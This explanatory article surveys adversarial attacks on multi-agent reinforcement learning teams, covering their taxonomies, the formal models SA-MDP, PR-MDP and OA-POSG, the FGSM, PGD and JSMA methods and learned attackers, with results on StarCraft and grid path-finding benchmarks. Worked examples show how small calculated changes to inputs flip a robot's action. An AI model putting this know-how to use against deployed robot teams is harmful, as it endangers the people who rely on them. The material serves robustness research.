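# Adversarial attacks on observations and actions in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and the limits of dataset augmentation as a defence

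## What are the agents, and where can an attacker interfere?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and reward in a shared environment. An agent can be a warehouse robot, a drone or a soldier in a computer game. Its policy, now usually a neural network, turns its observations into actions. In cooperative MARL, the agents work as a team and share one reward, so each does well only if the others do.

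A small, deliberately chosen change to a neural network's input can change its output a great deal, and such teams share this weakness. An attacker can also tamper with an action after the agent has chosen it. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of the field, defines an adversarial attack as deliberate interference with the environment that lowers an agent's performance and makes it act irrationally or against its own interest.

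### One time step of a team

In a simple example, four robots cross a warehouse floor to four different places. At the start of each time step, the environment is in some state, which is the true position of every robot, obstacle and destination. Each robot receives only a local observation of the state, for instance the few squares of floor around it, and its policy turns that observation into an action such as "left" or "wait". The four actions form the joint action. The environment carries it out, moves to the next state and gives the team a reward, and then the next step begins.

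An observation attack enters between the environment and the policy. The robot's view now contains a wall that does not exist, while the floor itself stays as it was. An action attack enters between the policy and the environment: the robot sees correctly and chooses "left", and its motors receive "right". Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write out the order of events for an attacker who does both:

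true observation o → altered observation õ → chosen action â → executed action ã → next state and reward

The next state and the reward depend on the executed action, ã. An observation attack therefore does harm in a given step only if it changes the action the policy picks. An action attack bypasses the policy, so the robot cannot prevent the first wrong move, however well it reads its surroundings. It and its teammates can at most recover from the resulting position.

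The standard formal model of the loop is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the joint action. Lee and colleagues write the model as ⟨N, S, A, P, Ω, O, R, γ⟩:

- N is the set of agents, numbered 1 to n.
- S is the set of possible states of the environment.
- A is the set of joint actions. A joint action a contains one action aᵢ for each agent i.
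- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the next state is s′ when the team takes joint action a in state s.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- O(s, i) is the observation that agent i receives in state s.
- R(s, a, s′) is the reward, the same for the whole team.
- γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

The team aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

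A policy πᵢ(aᵢ | τᵢ) sets the probability of each action given τᵢ, the agent's own history of observations and actions. The history matters because a single observation often leaves out too much. Samvelyan and colleagues compared agents with and without memory and found that memory made no difference in an easy battle but was crucial in one where three units have to keep retreating from five while shooting at them. Memory can also prolong an attack's effect, because a false observation stays in the history and can still influence the agent's actions after the attack has stopped.

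An observation attack replaces the output of O and leaves the state unchanged. An action attack replaces aᵢ before P and R apply. Lee and colleagues prove that, for any given pair of such attackers, the attack can be treated as part of the environment. The result is another Dec-POMDP, in which every joint policy has the same value as it has under attack. Ordinary training algorithms can therefore run unmodified on a team under attack, which is the formal basis for training on perturbed data. The theorem assumes that the attacker's rule stays fixed, so it gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes the rule after training.

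### Training together, acting alone

A central controller for eight agents with 14 actions each would have to choose among 14⁸ joint actions, about 1.5 billion. It would also need communication links that a real team may lack. The usual compromise is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training takes place in a simulator or laboratory, where the learning algorithm can use the true state and every agent's history. After training, each agent chooses its actions using only its own history.

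This helps an attacker because the true state and the teammates' observations, which would expose a false reading, are available during training but not during execution. *SMACv2* (2022), a paper on a later version of the StarCraft benchmark, notes that the units have no explicit channel for sharing what they observe at test time.

Two families of training algorithm recur in the literature on attacks. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2020) describes one of them, QMIX, in full. Each agent has a network that gives every available action a score, Qᵢ(τᵢ, aᵢ), and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Because the team shares one reward, the reward alone can't be used to identify whose action earned it. QMIX therefore adds a mixing network, which combines the agents' scores into a single estimate,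 Q_tot, of the team's future reward. Training adjusts all the networks together until Q_tot matches the reward just received plus γ times the best Q_tot at the next step. The mixing is monotonic, meaning that ∂Q_tot/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every agent, so a rise in one agent's score never lowers Q_tot. The agents' individual best actions therefore also form the joint action with the highest Q_tot. QMIX enforces this condition by allowing only non-negative weights in the mixing network, and a further network sets those weights from the true state. After training, the agents can act without the mixing network.

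Monotonic mixing limits the payoffs that QMIX can represent. Suppose two agents each choose A or B, and the team earns 2 if both choose A, 8 if both choose B, and 1 if they differ. The first agent's better action depends on what the second does at the same moment, so no monotonic combination of separate scores can reproduce these payoffs, and QMIX has to approximate them. Teamwork often requires agents to match each other's moves in this way.

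Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. A policy network outputs a probability for each action, and a value network estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. Training makes an action more probable if it turns out better than this estimate and less probable if it turns out worse. Clipping removes the incentive to move a probability far from its old value in one update; a typical clip width is 0.2, or a change of about 20%. PPO learns from fresh experience of the current policy, whereas QMIX also learns from stored old games. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) studied the multi-agent version, MAPPO, in which the value network receives global information. Agents use the value network only in training, so execution stays decentralised. If the value network also sees only local observations,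 the method is called independent PPO (IPPO).

Researchers using either family commonly give identical agents one shared network because this speeds up learning. Sharing a network also means that an input change that misleads one agent will mislead any teammate that receives the same input.

### The two test environments

Samvelyan and colleagues built the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) from small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each learning agent commands one unit, and the game's scripted AI commands the enemy. The benchmark's official list has 14 battles. Many studies use the map 8m, which sets eight marines against eight others and is not on that list.

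A marine sees everything within a radius of nine and can shoot within a radius of six. Lee and colleagues count 80 numbers in its observation in 8m, compared with 168 in the true state that the algorithm uses in training. The observation includes the distance, relative position and health of the units in view, and 35 of its numbers describe the seven teammates. SMAC divides every feature by its maximum, so an attack that shifts an entry by 0.1 shifts the feature by a tenth of its maximum. A dead teammate and one out of sight look the same to the agent. If an attacker blanks out a teammate's entries, the agent therefore gets the kind of observation it often received in training, and it cannot detect the attack from that observation alone.

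Each marine has 14 actions: four moves, "stop", a "no-op" for dead units only, and one attack for each of the eight enemies. The team earns reward for the damage it deals, with bonuses for kills and for victory. Studies report the win rate, which is the share of games won, and a game that runs out of time counts as a defeat. Samvelyan and colleagues recommend test rounds of 32 games. A single game then changes the win rate by about three percentage points, so small differences mean little unless they persist across several training runs.

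Without an attacker, 8m is easy. Yu and colleagues report median win rates of 100% for MAPPO and 97.7% for QMIX, compared with 88.3% and 9.4% on the harder map 6h_vs_8z. An easy map suits the study of attacks because the win rate of a team that wins nearly every game has plenty of room to fall. Clean performance, meaning performance without an attacker, still varies with the training set-up. Lee and colleagues' QMIX team won 92.8% of its games on 8m. A fair comparison therefore uses attacked and clean results from the same study.

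The second environment, POGEMA (Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues, 2022), is a grid on which agents must reach their goals without getting in each other's way. In each step an agent moves to one of four neighbouring cells or waits. It observes a square patch around itself as three tables of zeros and ones, which mark the obstacles, the other agents and the direction of its goal. If a move would cause a collision, the agent stays where it is, so an attack cannot make it crash. Attacks instead cause detours and blocked passages, which lead to failure if agents don't reach their goals within the time limit.

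Skrynnik, Andreychuk and colleagues (2024) note in *POGEMA*, a paper on the extended benchmark, that the problem resembles that of automated warehouses, where robots move in synchronised steps. In their comparison of 12 methods, central planners with a view of the whole map did best on most measures, and pure MARL methods often did much worse. Learned policies are appealing because they don't need a central controller, and doing without one can cut costs considerably.

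*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) uses a small version, with four agents on an 8×8 grid, a 5×5 view per agent (75 numbers) and 64 steps. Each agent receives a reward for reaching its own goal and small penalties for delay and collisions. This differs from the shared reward of a strict Dec-POMDP, although POGEMA also offers a shared version. The agents still depend on one another, because one agent in the wrong cell can delay the rest.

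"Success rate" can mean two things. The individual success rate, which Ahmed reports, is the share of agents that reach their goals. The cooperative success rate is the share of episodes in which every agent does. An episode in which three of four robots arrive scores 75% on the first measure and zero on the second. Ahmed's undefended team has an individual success rate of 95.8% without an attack. If the four arrivals were independent, all four robots would arrive in only about 84% of episodes. A StarCraft win rate is closer to the cooperative measure, since the team wins or loses as a whole, so it makes little sense to compare a fall in win rate with a fall in individual success rate.

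### Attacks on finished policies, and who could carry them out

An attacker can interfere while the agents are learning, which is called poisoning, or after they have finished, which is called an execution-time attack. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) analyses a poisoning attacker who sits between the agents and the environment and alters both their actions and their rewards until they learn a policy of the attacker's choosing. The policy stays damaged even if the attacker then leaves. An execution-time attack doesn't change the policy, so the attacker has to be present during the attack, and agents that restart with clean observations and unaltered actions perform as well as before. From here on, "attack" means an execution-time attack. A defender who deliberately adds perturbed data to training is not poisoning the agents,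 even if the alterations look the same.

In a real system, an observation attack needs access to a sensor or to the software between the sensor and the policy. An action attack needs access to the path between the policy and the motors. Standen and colleagues suggest that a cyber-physical attack, which reaches machinery through the computers that run it, could provide this access. Some disturbances occur without an attacker. Ahmed points to sensors that report nonexistent obstacles, and robots do not always execute commands exactly.

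It is less clear how realistic the deliberate versions are. Ahmed's strongest attacks add a calculated amount to the policy's inputs at every step. This requires access to the robot's internal software, and an intruder with that access may find simpler ways to do harm. The seven action attacks that Standen and colleagues list all ran in simulators.

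## How are attacks on observations and actions classified?

Most classifications start with where the attacker enters the loop, but attacks that enter at the same point can differ in other ways. Random noise on a robot's sensor and a calculated change that steers the robot to a particular cell are both observation attacks, but the calculated change requires knowledge of the policy, has a specific aim and may need only a few time steps. Every attack can therefore be placed on four separate axes: what the attacker alters, what they know, what they want and how much they can interfere.

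### The five attack vectors

Standen and colleagues organised their survey around the means of attack, which they call the attack vector, as in computer security. They searched leading conferences for work since 2010, added papers that cite three well-known studies, and collected 350 papers. To be included, a paper had to contain an execution-time attack or a defence against one, report experiments and run to at least five pages. These criteria left 85 papers, and 57 remained in the final set. The preprint appeared in 2023 and the journal version in *ACM Computing Surveys* in 2025.

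The survey distinguishes five vectors:

- Action perturbation: the survey's term for an action attack.
- Observation perturbation: its term for an observation attack.
- Communication perturbation: the attacker intercepts a message between agents and alters it.
- Malicious communication: the attacker has a channel to the agents and sends harmful messages of its own.
- Natural adversarial examples: the attacker takes legal actions in the environment and so brings about real situations that the victims handle badly.

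Very little of the surveyed work concerns teams. All seven action attacks used single-agent models, and the survey found only one defence against action attacks. Two papers dealt with altered messages, but one of them studied object recognition from several viewpoints and did not involve reinforcement learning. The survey cites 30 papers that describe their problem as an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), in which a single agent sees the whole state, and two that use the Dec-POMDP. One of these two, by Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), attacked a QMIX team through one agent's observations. The taxonomy is therefore largely based on single-agent work, and Standen and colleagues extended it to teams by reasoning about what else could go wrong there.

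Other surveys classify attacks by the part of the decision process that the attacker alters. According to Standen and colleagues, Ilahi and colleagues (2021) used four categories (reward, action, state and agent) and covered both poisoning and execution-time attacks. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also classifies attacks this way. For cooperative teams, *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses three categories: observations, actions and the environment.

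Standen and colleagues reasonably object that such schemes have no proper place for attacks on messages or for hostile opponents. For plain observation and action attacks, though, the two approaches agree. Sorting by the altered part shows which term of the formal model changes, which a defender needs to know to generate perturbed training data. Sorting by vector identifies the access the attacker needs, and this helps a defender choose security measures. For example, a false entry in a robot's input could come from a hacked sensor or a forged radio message, and stopping each would take different measures.

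Papers use the word "state" in different ways. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) treats attacks on states, observations, actions and rewards as separate classes. There, a state attack changes the environment itself, for example by moving an obstacle. In other papers, a "state perturbation" often changes only the state as the agent perceives it, which makes it an observation attack in the terms used here.

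### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker can read the policy's weights and calculate how each input affects the output, while a black-box attacker cannot. Among the surveyed papers, 25 used white-box attacks, 21 used black-box attacks and 4 used attacks that need no information about the victim. Some papers appear in two groups.

Black-box attackers differ in how much access they have. Some can query the policy, while others have to train a substitute network and hope that an attack computed on it also works on the real policy. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates black-box attackers who have access to the agents' observations from those who don't.

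White-box attacks also differ in what the attacker needs. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several attacks on observations. Random perturbation draws each change uniformly between −ε and ε and requires no knowledge. The maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs the policy, because it looks for the input change that moves the agent's action furthest from its normal one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues introduced MAD in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020), partly because many earlier attacks relied on the critic, a value network from training. The Max-Cost and Max-Reward attacks in the 2026 comparison do use critics. A MAPPO team doesn't need its critic after training, so an attacker who gains access to the deployed robots might not find one there.

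*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) defines two action attacks. The survey by Standen and colleagues records both as using no information. However, the paper defines the attacker as following whichever rule minimises the agent's reward, and finding that rule takes a good deal of information about the task and the policy.

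### What the attacker wants

Standen and colleagues classify attacks by four aims. In an untargeted attack, the attacker tries to change the agent's behaviour in any way. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the agent take a chosen action, and in a state-based attack, to lead it to a chosen state. In a reward-based attack, the attacker usually tries to lower the victim's reward, though the category also includes attackers who want to raise their own. Reward-based aims are the most common, with 27 papers, followed by untargeted (15), state-based (four) and targeted (three). A paper can count under more than one aim.

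Changing an agent's action doesn't always lower the reward. A robot that meant to pass a shelf on the left may arrive just as soon if it passes on the right. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026), a later study of altered messages, distinguishes "attack success", a change in the victim's action, from "attack impact", the resulting loss of performance. It reports that some attacked teams even did better than the same teams without an attack, probably because training had left them with mediocre policies.

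The survey does not always keep these aims apart. It lists MAD as reward-based, although MAD maximises the change in the action regardless of reward. The Max-Reward attack fits none of the four aims well. It targets safe MARL, which trains agents to earn reward while keeping a separate safety cost low, and it alters observations to maximise the victim's predicted reward. This can undermine safety, presumably because an agent that pursues reward hard enough will neglect the safety cost, and a defender who monitored only the reward might not notice the attack.

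Some attacks pursue one aim to achieve another. AdapAM, the method in *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), makes an agent take a specific action in order to degrade the team's performance. A learned attacker uses the state to pick both a victim and a harmful action for it. The method then searches for a false observation that makes the victim choose that action.

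Attackers who want to lower the reward also differ in how far ahead they plan. The *Empirical Study* separates greedy attacks, which use a rule of thumb for the present step, from learned attacks, which are trained with reinforcement learning to cause long-term damage. Defenders often can't know an attacker's aim in advance, so Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, model a continuum of attacker types, each with its own objective, and assume the team is uncertain which type it faces.

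### The attack budget

The attack budget limits how large a change is, which parts of the input it affects, when it occurs and how many agents it reaches. These limits make attacks comparable. Without them, an attacker could replace the whole observation at every step, and researchers would learn little about the policy.

An attack's magnitude can be interpreted only if one knows how it was measured. A limit of 0.1 on each entry of a marine's observation in the StarCraft map 8m allows all 80 entries to shift by 0.1 at once, a change with a Euclidean length of 0.1 × √80, or about 0.89. If 0.1 is instead the limit on the Euclidean length, an attacker who spreads the change evenly can shift each entry by only about 0.011. The 2023 survey's formal model uses a limit per entry, while *Finding the Weakest Link* uses a limit on length.

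Small changes became standard in work on images, where a human viewer shouldn't notice them, but people don't inspect the 80 numbers a marine observes. Standen and colleagues make the same point about messages between agents, which humans may be unable to read, so an attacker may not need to keep the change small. All the observation attacks they found altered continuous values, and they leave open how well such attacks would work on discrete ones. In POGEMA, for example, observations contain only zeros and ones, so adding 0.1 to an entry produces a value that never occurs in a genuine observation, and a simple input check could catch it.

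Scope is the part of the observation that the attacker may change. Patch attacks alter a small area, sometimes by a large amount. They are easier to carry out in the physical world because the attacker might only need to control the appearance of one object in view. Generalisation attacks, as the survey calls them, change the entire image in ways a person would easily cope with, such as rotating it or swapping its colours.

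The simplest timing is to attack at every step. The strategically timed attack of Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) is used only at steps where the agent's highest and lowest action scores are far apart, because a wrong choice should do the most harm there. Their paper also describes the enchanting attack, which plans a series of changes to lure the agent to a chosen state. The look-ahead action-space attack, one of the seven action attacks in the survey, spreads a limited amount of change over several time steps.

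Attacks can be classified by their number of victims only when there is more than one agent. The *Empirical Study* tests attacks on a single agent and on all agents as separate conditions, and AdapAM can choose a different victim as the state changes. Li, Guo and colleagues assume that any member of the team may start to take worst-case actions, through a fault or an attack, and that the others don't know in advance which one will.

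The attack rate per agent and the number of agents attacked also combine to determine how often a team is affected. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of replacing each agent's action at each step, independently of the others. A single agent then has its action replaced in 10% of steps, but a team of four has at least one action replaced in 34% of steps, and a team of eight in 57%. A "10% attack" on a team is therefore ambiguous unless the study states whether the figure applies to each agent or to the whole team.

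The table places nine attacks on these axes. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) supply the attack on messages.

| Attack | What it alters | Knowledge | Aim | Budget | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random perturbation | Observation | None | No specific aim | Each entry within ±ε, for chosen agents | Team |
| Maximal action difference, by Zhang and colleagues | Observation | White-box (policy) | Largest change of action | A set of permitted false states | Single agent, later teams |
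| Strategically timed attack | Observation | White-box | Lower reward | Selected steps only | Single agent |
| Enchanting attack | Observation | White-box | Chosen state | A planned series of steps | Single agent |
| Attack of Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues | Observation | White-box | Lower team reward | One agent | QMIX team |
| AdapAM | Observation | Black-box | Chosen action, to lower team performance | One victim at a time, change limited by ε | Team |
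| Probabilistic action attack, by Tessler and colleagues | Action | Enough to find the worst action | Lower reward | Any action, with probability α per step | Single agent |
| Look-ahead action-space attack | Action | White-box | Lower reward | Total change across several steps | Single agent |
| Message attack, by Xue and colleagues | Message | Black-box | Lower team reward | Messages only | Communicating teams |

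### Formal models for one agent

Formal models turn these descriptions into precise conditions. For observations, the standard single-agent model is the state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP, of Zhang and colleagues. It adds one element to an ordinary MDP: a set B(s) of the false states that the attacker may present when the true state is s. B(s) might contain all the positions within a GPS receiver's margin of error. The attacker is a function ν that picks one of them:

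a ~ π(a | ν(s)), with ν(s) ∈ B(s)

s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a)

The policy π acts on the false state ν(s), but the environment transitions from the true state s. Zhang and colleagues assume that ν depends only on the current state and doesn't change over time.

For a fixed ν, the attack is part of the agent's environment, much as in Lee and colleagues' theorem about fixed attackers. The problem is harder when the attacker picks the worst ν for each policy, because the attack then changes whenever the defender changes the policy. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can still compute how well a given policy does against its own worst attacker. They also prove that there isn't always a policy that is at least as good as every other in every state.

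Their example is a toy environment with three states. The attacker shows the agent state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3. The policy that is optimal without an attack now earns nothing, because it always chooses the best action for the wrong state. A policy that acts at random ignores its observations, so the attack doesn't affect it and it still earns some reward. The example is artificial, but it shows that robustness to false observations can conflict with making good use of accurate ones.

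For actions, Tessler and colleagues defined two models. In the probabilistic action-robust MDP, or PR-MDP, the attacker takes control with probability α at each step. If π is the agent's policy and π̄ the attacker's, the executed action follows the mixture

π_mix(a | s) = (1 − α) π(a | s) + α π̄(a | s)

In the noisy action-robust MDP, or NR-MDP, the attacker interferes at every step but only in part. If the agent chooses a and the attacker ā, the environment carries out

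ã = (1 − α) a + α ā

Suppose a motor accepts commands from −1 to 1, the agent chooses 0.8, the attacker chooses −1, and α is 0.1. In the PR-MDP, the motor receives 0.8 nine times out of ten and −1 otherwise. In the NR-MDP, it receives 0.62 every time. Tessler and colleagues compare the PR-MDP to a sudden push and the NR-MDP to a constant force, such as the effect of a robot weighing more than it did in training.

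Averaging requires continuous actions. A grid has no action one tenth of the way from "left" to "right", so only the PR-MDP carries over directly to POGEMA or SMAC. The PR-MDP is also easier to solve. Tessler and colleagues prove that it always has an optimal policy that picks a single action in each state, whereas in an NR-MDP the agent may have to randomise.

### Formal models for many agents

Standen and colleagues extended these models to several agents. They started from the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), which resembles a Dec-POMDP except that each agent i has its own reward Rᵢ. A cooperative team is the special case in which all the rewards are equal.

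Their observation-adversarial POSG, or OA-POSG, adds four elements for each agent. The function vᵢ computes the false observation. The tempo Θᵢ determines whether the attacker strikes in a given state, the magnitude Δᵢ is the largest permitted change to any single entry, and the scope Σᵢ selects the entries that the attacker may change. Agent i receives

õᵢ = vᵢ(oᵢ, Δᵢ, Σᵢ(s)) if Θᵢ(s) ≤ α, and õᵢ = oᵢ otherwise

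An attack on one marine in 8m could alter only the 35 observation entries about teammates (its scope), with a magnitude of 0.1, and only when an enemy is in range (its tempo). It would never alter the other 45 entries, and it would leave the whole observation unchanged when no enemy is in range.

The action-robust POSG, or AR-POSG, does the same for actions:

ãᵢ = vᵢ(oᵢ, aᵢ, Δᵢ) if Θᵢ(s) ≤ α, and ãᵢ = aᵢ otherwise

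The budget for an action attack has no scope term. Its magnitude is the largest permitted distance between the chosen and the executed action, which suits continuous actions best. A marine's 14 discrete actions have no natural distance between them, so the budget consists only of the tempo and the number of victims.

The definitions are incomplete in places. The threshold α appears in both formulas but not in either list of the model's elements. *Finding the Weakest Link* defines the tempo more cleanly, as the probability of an attack in a given state, and adds a function that selects the victim. The OA-POSG and AR-POSG give each agent its own attack functions but set no explicit limit on how many agents the attacker may disturb at once, and for a team that limit may matter more than magnitude.

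Standen and colleagues' reason for preferring a POSG is also open to question. They argue that a Dec-POMDP cannot represent any of the five vectors because a shared reward leaves no room for an adversary. That argument works for a hostile player with its own reward. But in the OA-POSG and AR-POSG, the attacker who alters observations or actions is a set of functions rather than a player, and one could attach the same functions to a Dec-POMDP.

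### Disputed borders

Attacks on messages can often be classified as observation attacks. *Finding the Weakest Link* represents an agent's observation as its view of the environment followed by the messages it has received, so an attack on messages is an observation attack limited to the message entries. This classification doesn't fit every team. In CommNet, a method for learned communication, the output of a layer in one agent's network goes straight into a layer of another's, so the message never passes through an observation. In RIAL, another such method, an agent chooses its message from a fixed set as it would choose an action. Tampering with the message is then an action attack for the sender and an observation attack for the receiver.

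Standen and colleagues acknowledge both overlaps but treat messages separately because they raise problems of their own. An attacker can intercept network traffic without touching a sensor, and a single altered broadcast reaches several agents. Their distinction between altered and newly composed messages is also hard to apply. Xue and colleagues describe their method as generating malicious messages, but the survey classifies it as communication perturbation. How to classify message attacks hardly matters for SMAC, since its units have no explicit communication channel. The survey counts tampering with implicit communication, such as what a marine learns from seeing where its teammates stand, as an observation attack.

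An opponent's legal moves are easier to classify. In *SUB PLAY*, a study of hostile opponents, the attacker cannot alter the environment or the victims' observations and does harm only through its own play. The victims' observations are unusual but accurate, so legal moves do not meet the definition of an observation attack. Zhang and colleagues make the same distinction between the SA-MDP and a two-player game.

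The argument for treating the two kinds of attack together is that both give the policy an unfamiliar input, and broader training might help with both. In practice, they differ in the access the attacker needs. Standen and colleagues call natural adversarial examples the most feasible of the five vectors, because the attacker only needs to act in the environment, but also the most difficult and least effective. The distinction is less clear within a team. When an attacker takes over the actions of one robot in a team of four, the other three accurately observe a teammate behaving strangely, so their position is close to that of players facing a hostile opponent.

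Another dispute is whether attacks on observations and actions at the same time need their own model. Standen and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they had found no need for one, because an observation attack aims to change the action and an action attack does so directly. This reasoning is hard to fault for a single agent and an attacker with an unlimited budget. In a team, however, an attacker who controls one robot's motors may still gain from falsifying what the other robots see. Their survey also mentions that a combined attack might succeed with smaller changes to both observations and actions.

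Later work has made this remark out of date. McMahan and colleagues covered both kinds of attack in a single model for one agent before the end of 2023, and Lee and colleagues did so for cooperative teams in 2026. Standen and colleagues also seem to have moved to a single model, since *Finding the Weakest Link* cites the 2025 journal version of their survey for one "adversarial" POSG instead of the earlier two POSGs.

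## How does an attack on observations work?

An attacker who can alter an observation still has to find a harmful alteration. The standard methods come from research on image classifiers and use the gradient, which measures how fast the network's output changes as each input changes. Training uses gradients to adjust the network's weights, but the attacker keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the input instead.

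### FGSM: a single step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). Applied to a policy, it computes the false observation õ from the true observation o as

õ = o + ε · sign(∇ₒ J(θ, o, a))

θ denotes the policy's weights and a the action it would normally choose. J is a loss that grows as the policy becomes less likely to choose a. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient entry, so every input moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss.

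Suppose a robot's observation has three entries, and its policy prefers "wait" to "go" whenever

d = o₁ − 2o₂ + 0.5o₃

is positive. With o = (0.5, 0.2, 0.4), d is 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.3, and the robot waits. The gradient of d is (1, −2, 0.5), so an attacker who wants to lower d reduces o₁ and o₃ and raises o₂. With ε = 0.1, the observation becomes (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). Now d is 0.4 − 0.6 + 0.15 = −0.05, and the robot goes.

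The attack lowered d by 0.1 × (1 + 2 + 0.5) = 0.35, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. None of the three changes would have flipped the action alone, but together they did because each one lowered d. Random changes within ±0.1 per entry would flip it only about once in 400 tries. The sum grows with the number of inputs. If a policy had 80 inputs, like a marine's in the map 8m, and an average absolute weight of 1, shifting each input by only 0.01 could change d by 0.8.

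Goodfellow and his co-authors suspected that neural networks behave enough like weighted sums for the same trick to work on them. Their tests on images support this. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers.

### PGD: several smaller steps

FGSM computes the gradient once and takes a single step. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that it was designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest harmful change. The step can also overshoot. Suppose a robot's policy has one input o, and the robot waits when d = |o − 0.45| − 0.02 is positive and goes when it is negative. At o = 0.5, d is 0.03 and rises with o, so the attacker lowers o. With ε = 0.1, FGSM lands on 0.4, where d is 0.03 again and the robot still waits. A step of 0.04 would have reached 0.46, where d is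 −0.01 and the robot goes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made popular, therefore takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, a)))

The step size is α, and x₀ is the true observation or a random point near it. If an entry is more than ε from its true value, the projection Π moves it back to that limit. In the three-input example, PGD ends at the same point as FGSM because the gradient of a weighted sum is constant. On real networks, especially those trained to resist attacks, PGD finds harmful inputs that FGSM misses. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard attack for testing defences.

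These methods can be applied to a team by running them once per agent. Ahmed did this with the four robots on the POGEMA grid. At every time step, the attack altered each robot's observation to make its normal action less likely. A single FGSM step with a budget of 0.20 cut the individual success rate from 95.8% to 2.5%, the lowest rate among 21 attack settings. The robots share one network, so they tend to make the same mistakes, and a robot that turns the wrong way also blocks its neighbours.

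Ahmed kept all altered entries between 0 and 1, so an entry of 1 could fall only to 0.8 and an entry of 0 could rise only to 0.2. Rounding each entry to the nearest whole number would therefore restore the true observation exactly.

### Changing an action is not enough

Plain FGSM did much less damage than random actions in the first published attack on a cooperative team. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Dzeparoska et al., 2020) describes an attack on one unit of a five-unit QMIX team on the StarCraft map 2s3z. The team still won 28.7% of its games under FGSM, but only 3.4% when the same unit acted at random. FGSM makes the preferred action less likely but doesn't control which action replaces it, and the replacement is often nearly as good.

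An attack that changes the agent's action at every step can even protect the agent. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a small grid world in which the routes to the reward and the penalty share one move. An attacker who always pushes the agent away from its preferred action also pushes it away from that move, which keeps it from reaching the penalty. The most harmful attacker would let the agent make the shared move and interfere later.

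Lin and colleagues split the attack into two parts. They first used reinforcement learning to train an attacker to pick, at each step, the victim action that would most reduce the team's long-term reward. The four teammates kept their trained policies, so the attacker could treat them as part of the environment. This made the problem an ordinary single-agent one, with the sign of the team's reward reversed. Q_tot, QMIX's estimate of the team's future reward, was a poor guide to which actions were harmful, because the mixing network learns on the assumption that every agent picks its best action.

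The other part is to find a false observation that makes the victim choose the target action. This was harder than with images because the victim's observation had only 96 features, and changing one of them often moved the scores of all actions together. Increasing the victim's apparent health, for example, raises every action's score. Lin and colleagues adapted the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) to search for pairs of features that, when changed together, raise the target action's score and lower the others. If small steps failed, they tried larger ones.

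The full attack reduced the team's win rate from 98.9% to 0% and its average reward from 20 to 9.4. Each feature of the observation ranges from −1 to 1, and the changes added up to 8.3 per step on average. That would be about 0.09 per feature if spread evenly, but the method concentrates the change on a few features, so some moved much further.

The attack also reduced the team's win rate to zero when, instead of a learned target, it aimed for the action that the victim's own network scored lowest. This rule requires no training. With small fixed steps of 0.1, the team won 2% of its games against this rule and at least 81% against the learned targets. The most harmful action is useless as a target if no permitted observation makes the victim choose it. Lin and colleagues had anticipated this problem and penalised targets that scored far below the victim's preferred action, but the penalty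 hardly helped at that step size.

### Learning the false observation directly

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a second neural network to produce false observations directly, without using a target action. At each step, this attacker takes the true state s as input and outputs a change Δ, and the method trims s + Δ to fit the budget. The agent acts on the result, the environment returns a reward r, and the attacker receives −r. PPO trains the attacker as it would any other agent. The attacker does not need the agent's gradients because it learns by trial and error which false observations lower the reward.

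In simple settings, one can compute the worst attack on a fixed policy exactly, but a neural network only approximates it. Zhang and colleagues compared this approximation with earlier attacks on four simulated single-agent walking and running tasks. The table gives the average reward over 50 episodes for agents trained with ordinary PPO. Robust Sarsa, one of the earlier attacks, uses a specially trained value function.

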